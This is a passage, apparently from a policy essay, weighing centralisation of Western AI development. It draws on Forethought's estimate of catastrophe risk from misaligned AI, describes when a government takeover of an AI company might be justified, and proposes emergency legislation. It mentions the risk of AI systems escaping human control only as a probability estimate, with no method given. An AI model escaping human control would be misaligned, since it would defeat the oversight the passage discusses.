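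Forethought very tentatively reaches a similar conclusion, that centralising Western AI would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That judgment depends partly on how likely one thinks AI systems are to escape human control. Forethought's researchers put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who put it at 50% could reasonably accept a greater danger of dictatorship in return for a centralised project that could stop development, provided it really would.

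A takeover would be easiest to defend if oversight had already failed, for example because a company was hiding dangerous training runs or had become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. Even then, the government could keep its role small. Forethought suggests a central project that does only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then shares models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which adapt and sell them.

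Congress could write the rules for such an emergency in advance, specifying who may order a takeover, what evidence they need, and when control returns to the company unless Congress votes to extend the takeover. Without such a law, a president would have to improvise, as Truman did when he seized the steel mills.
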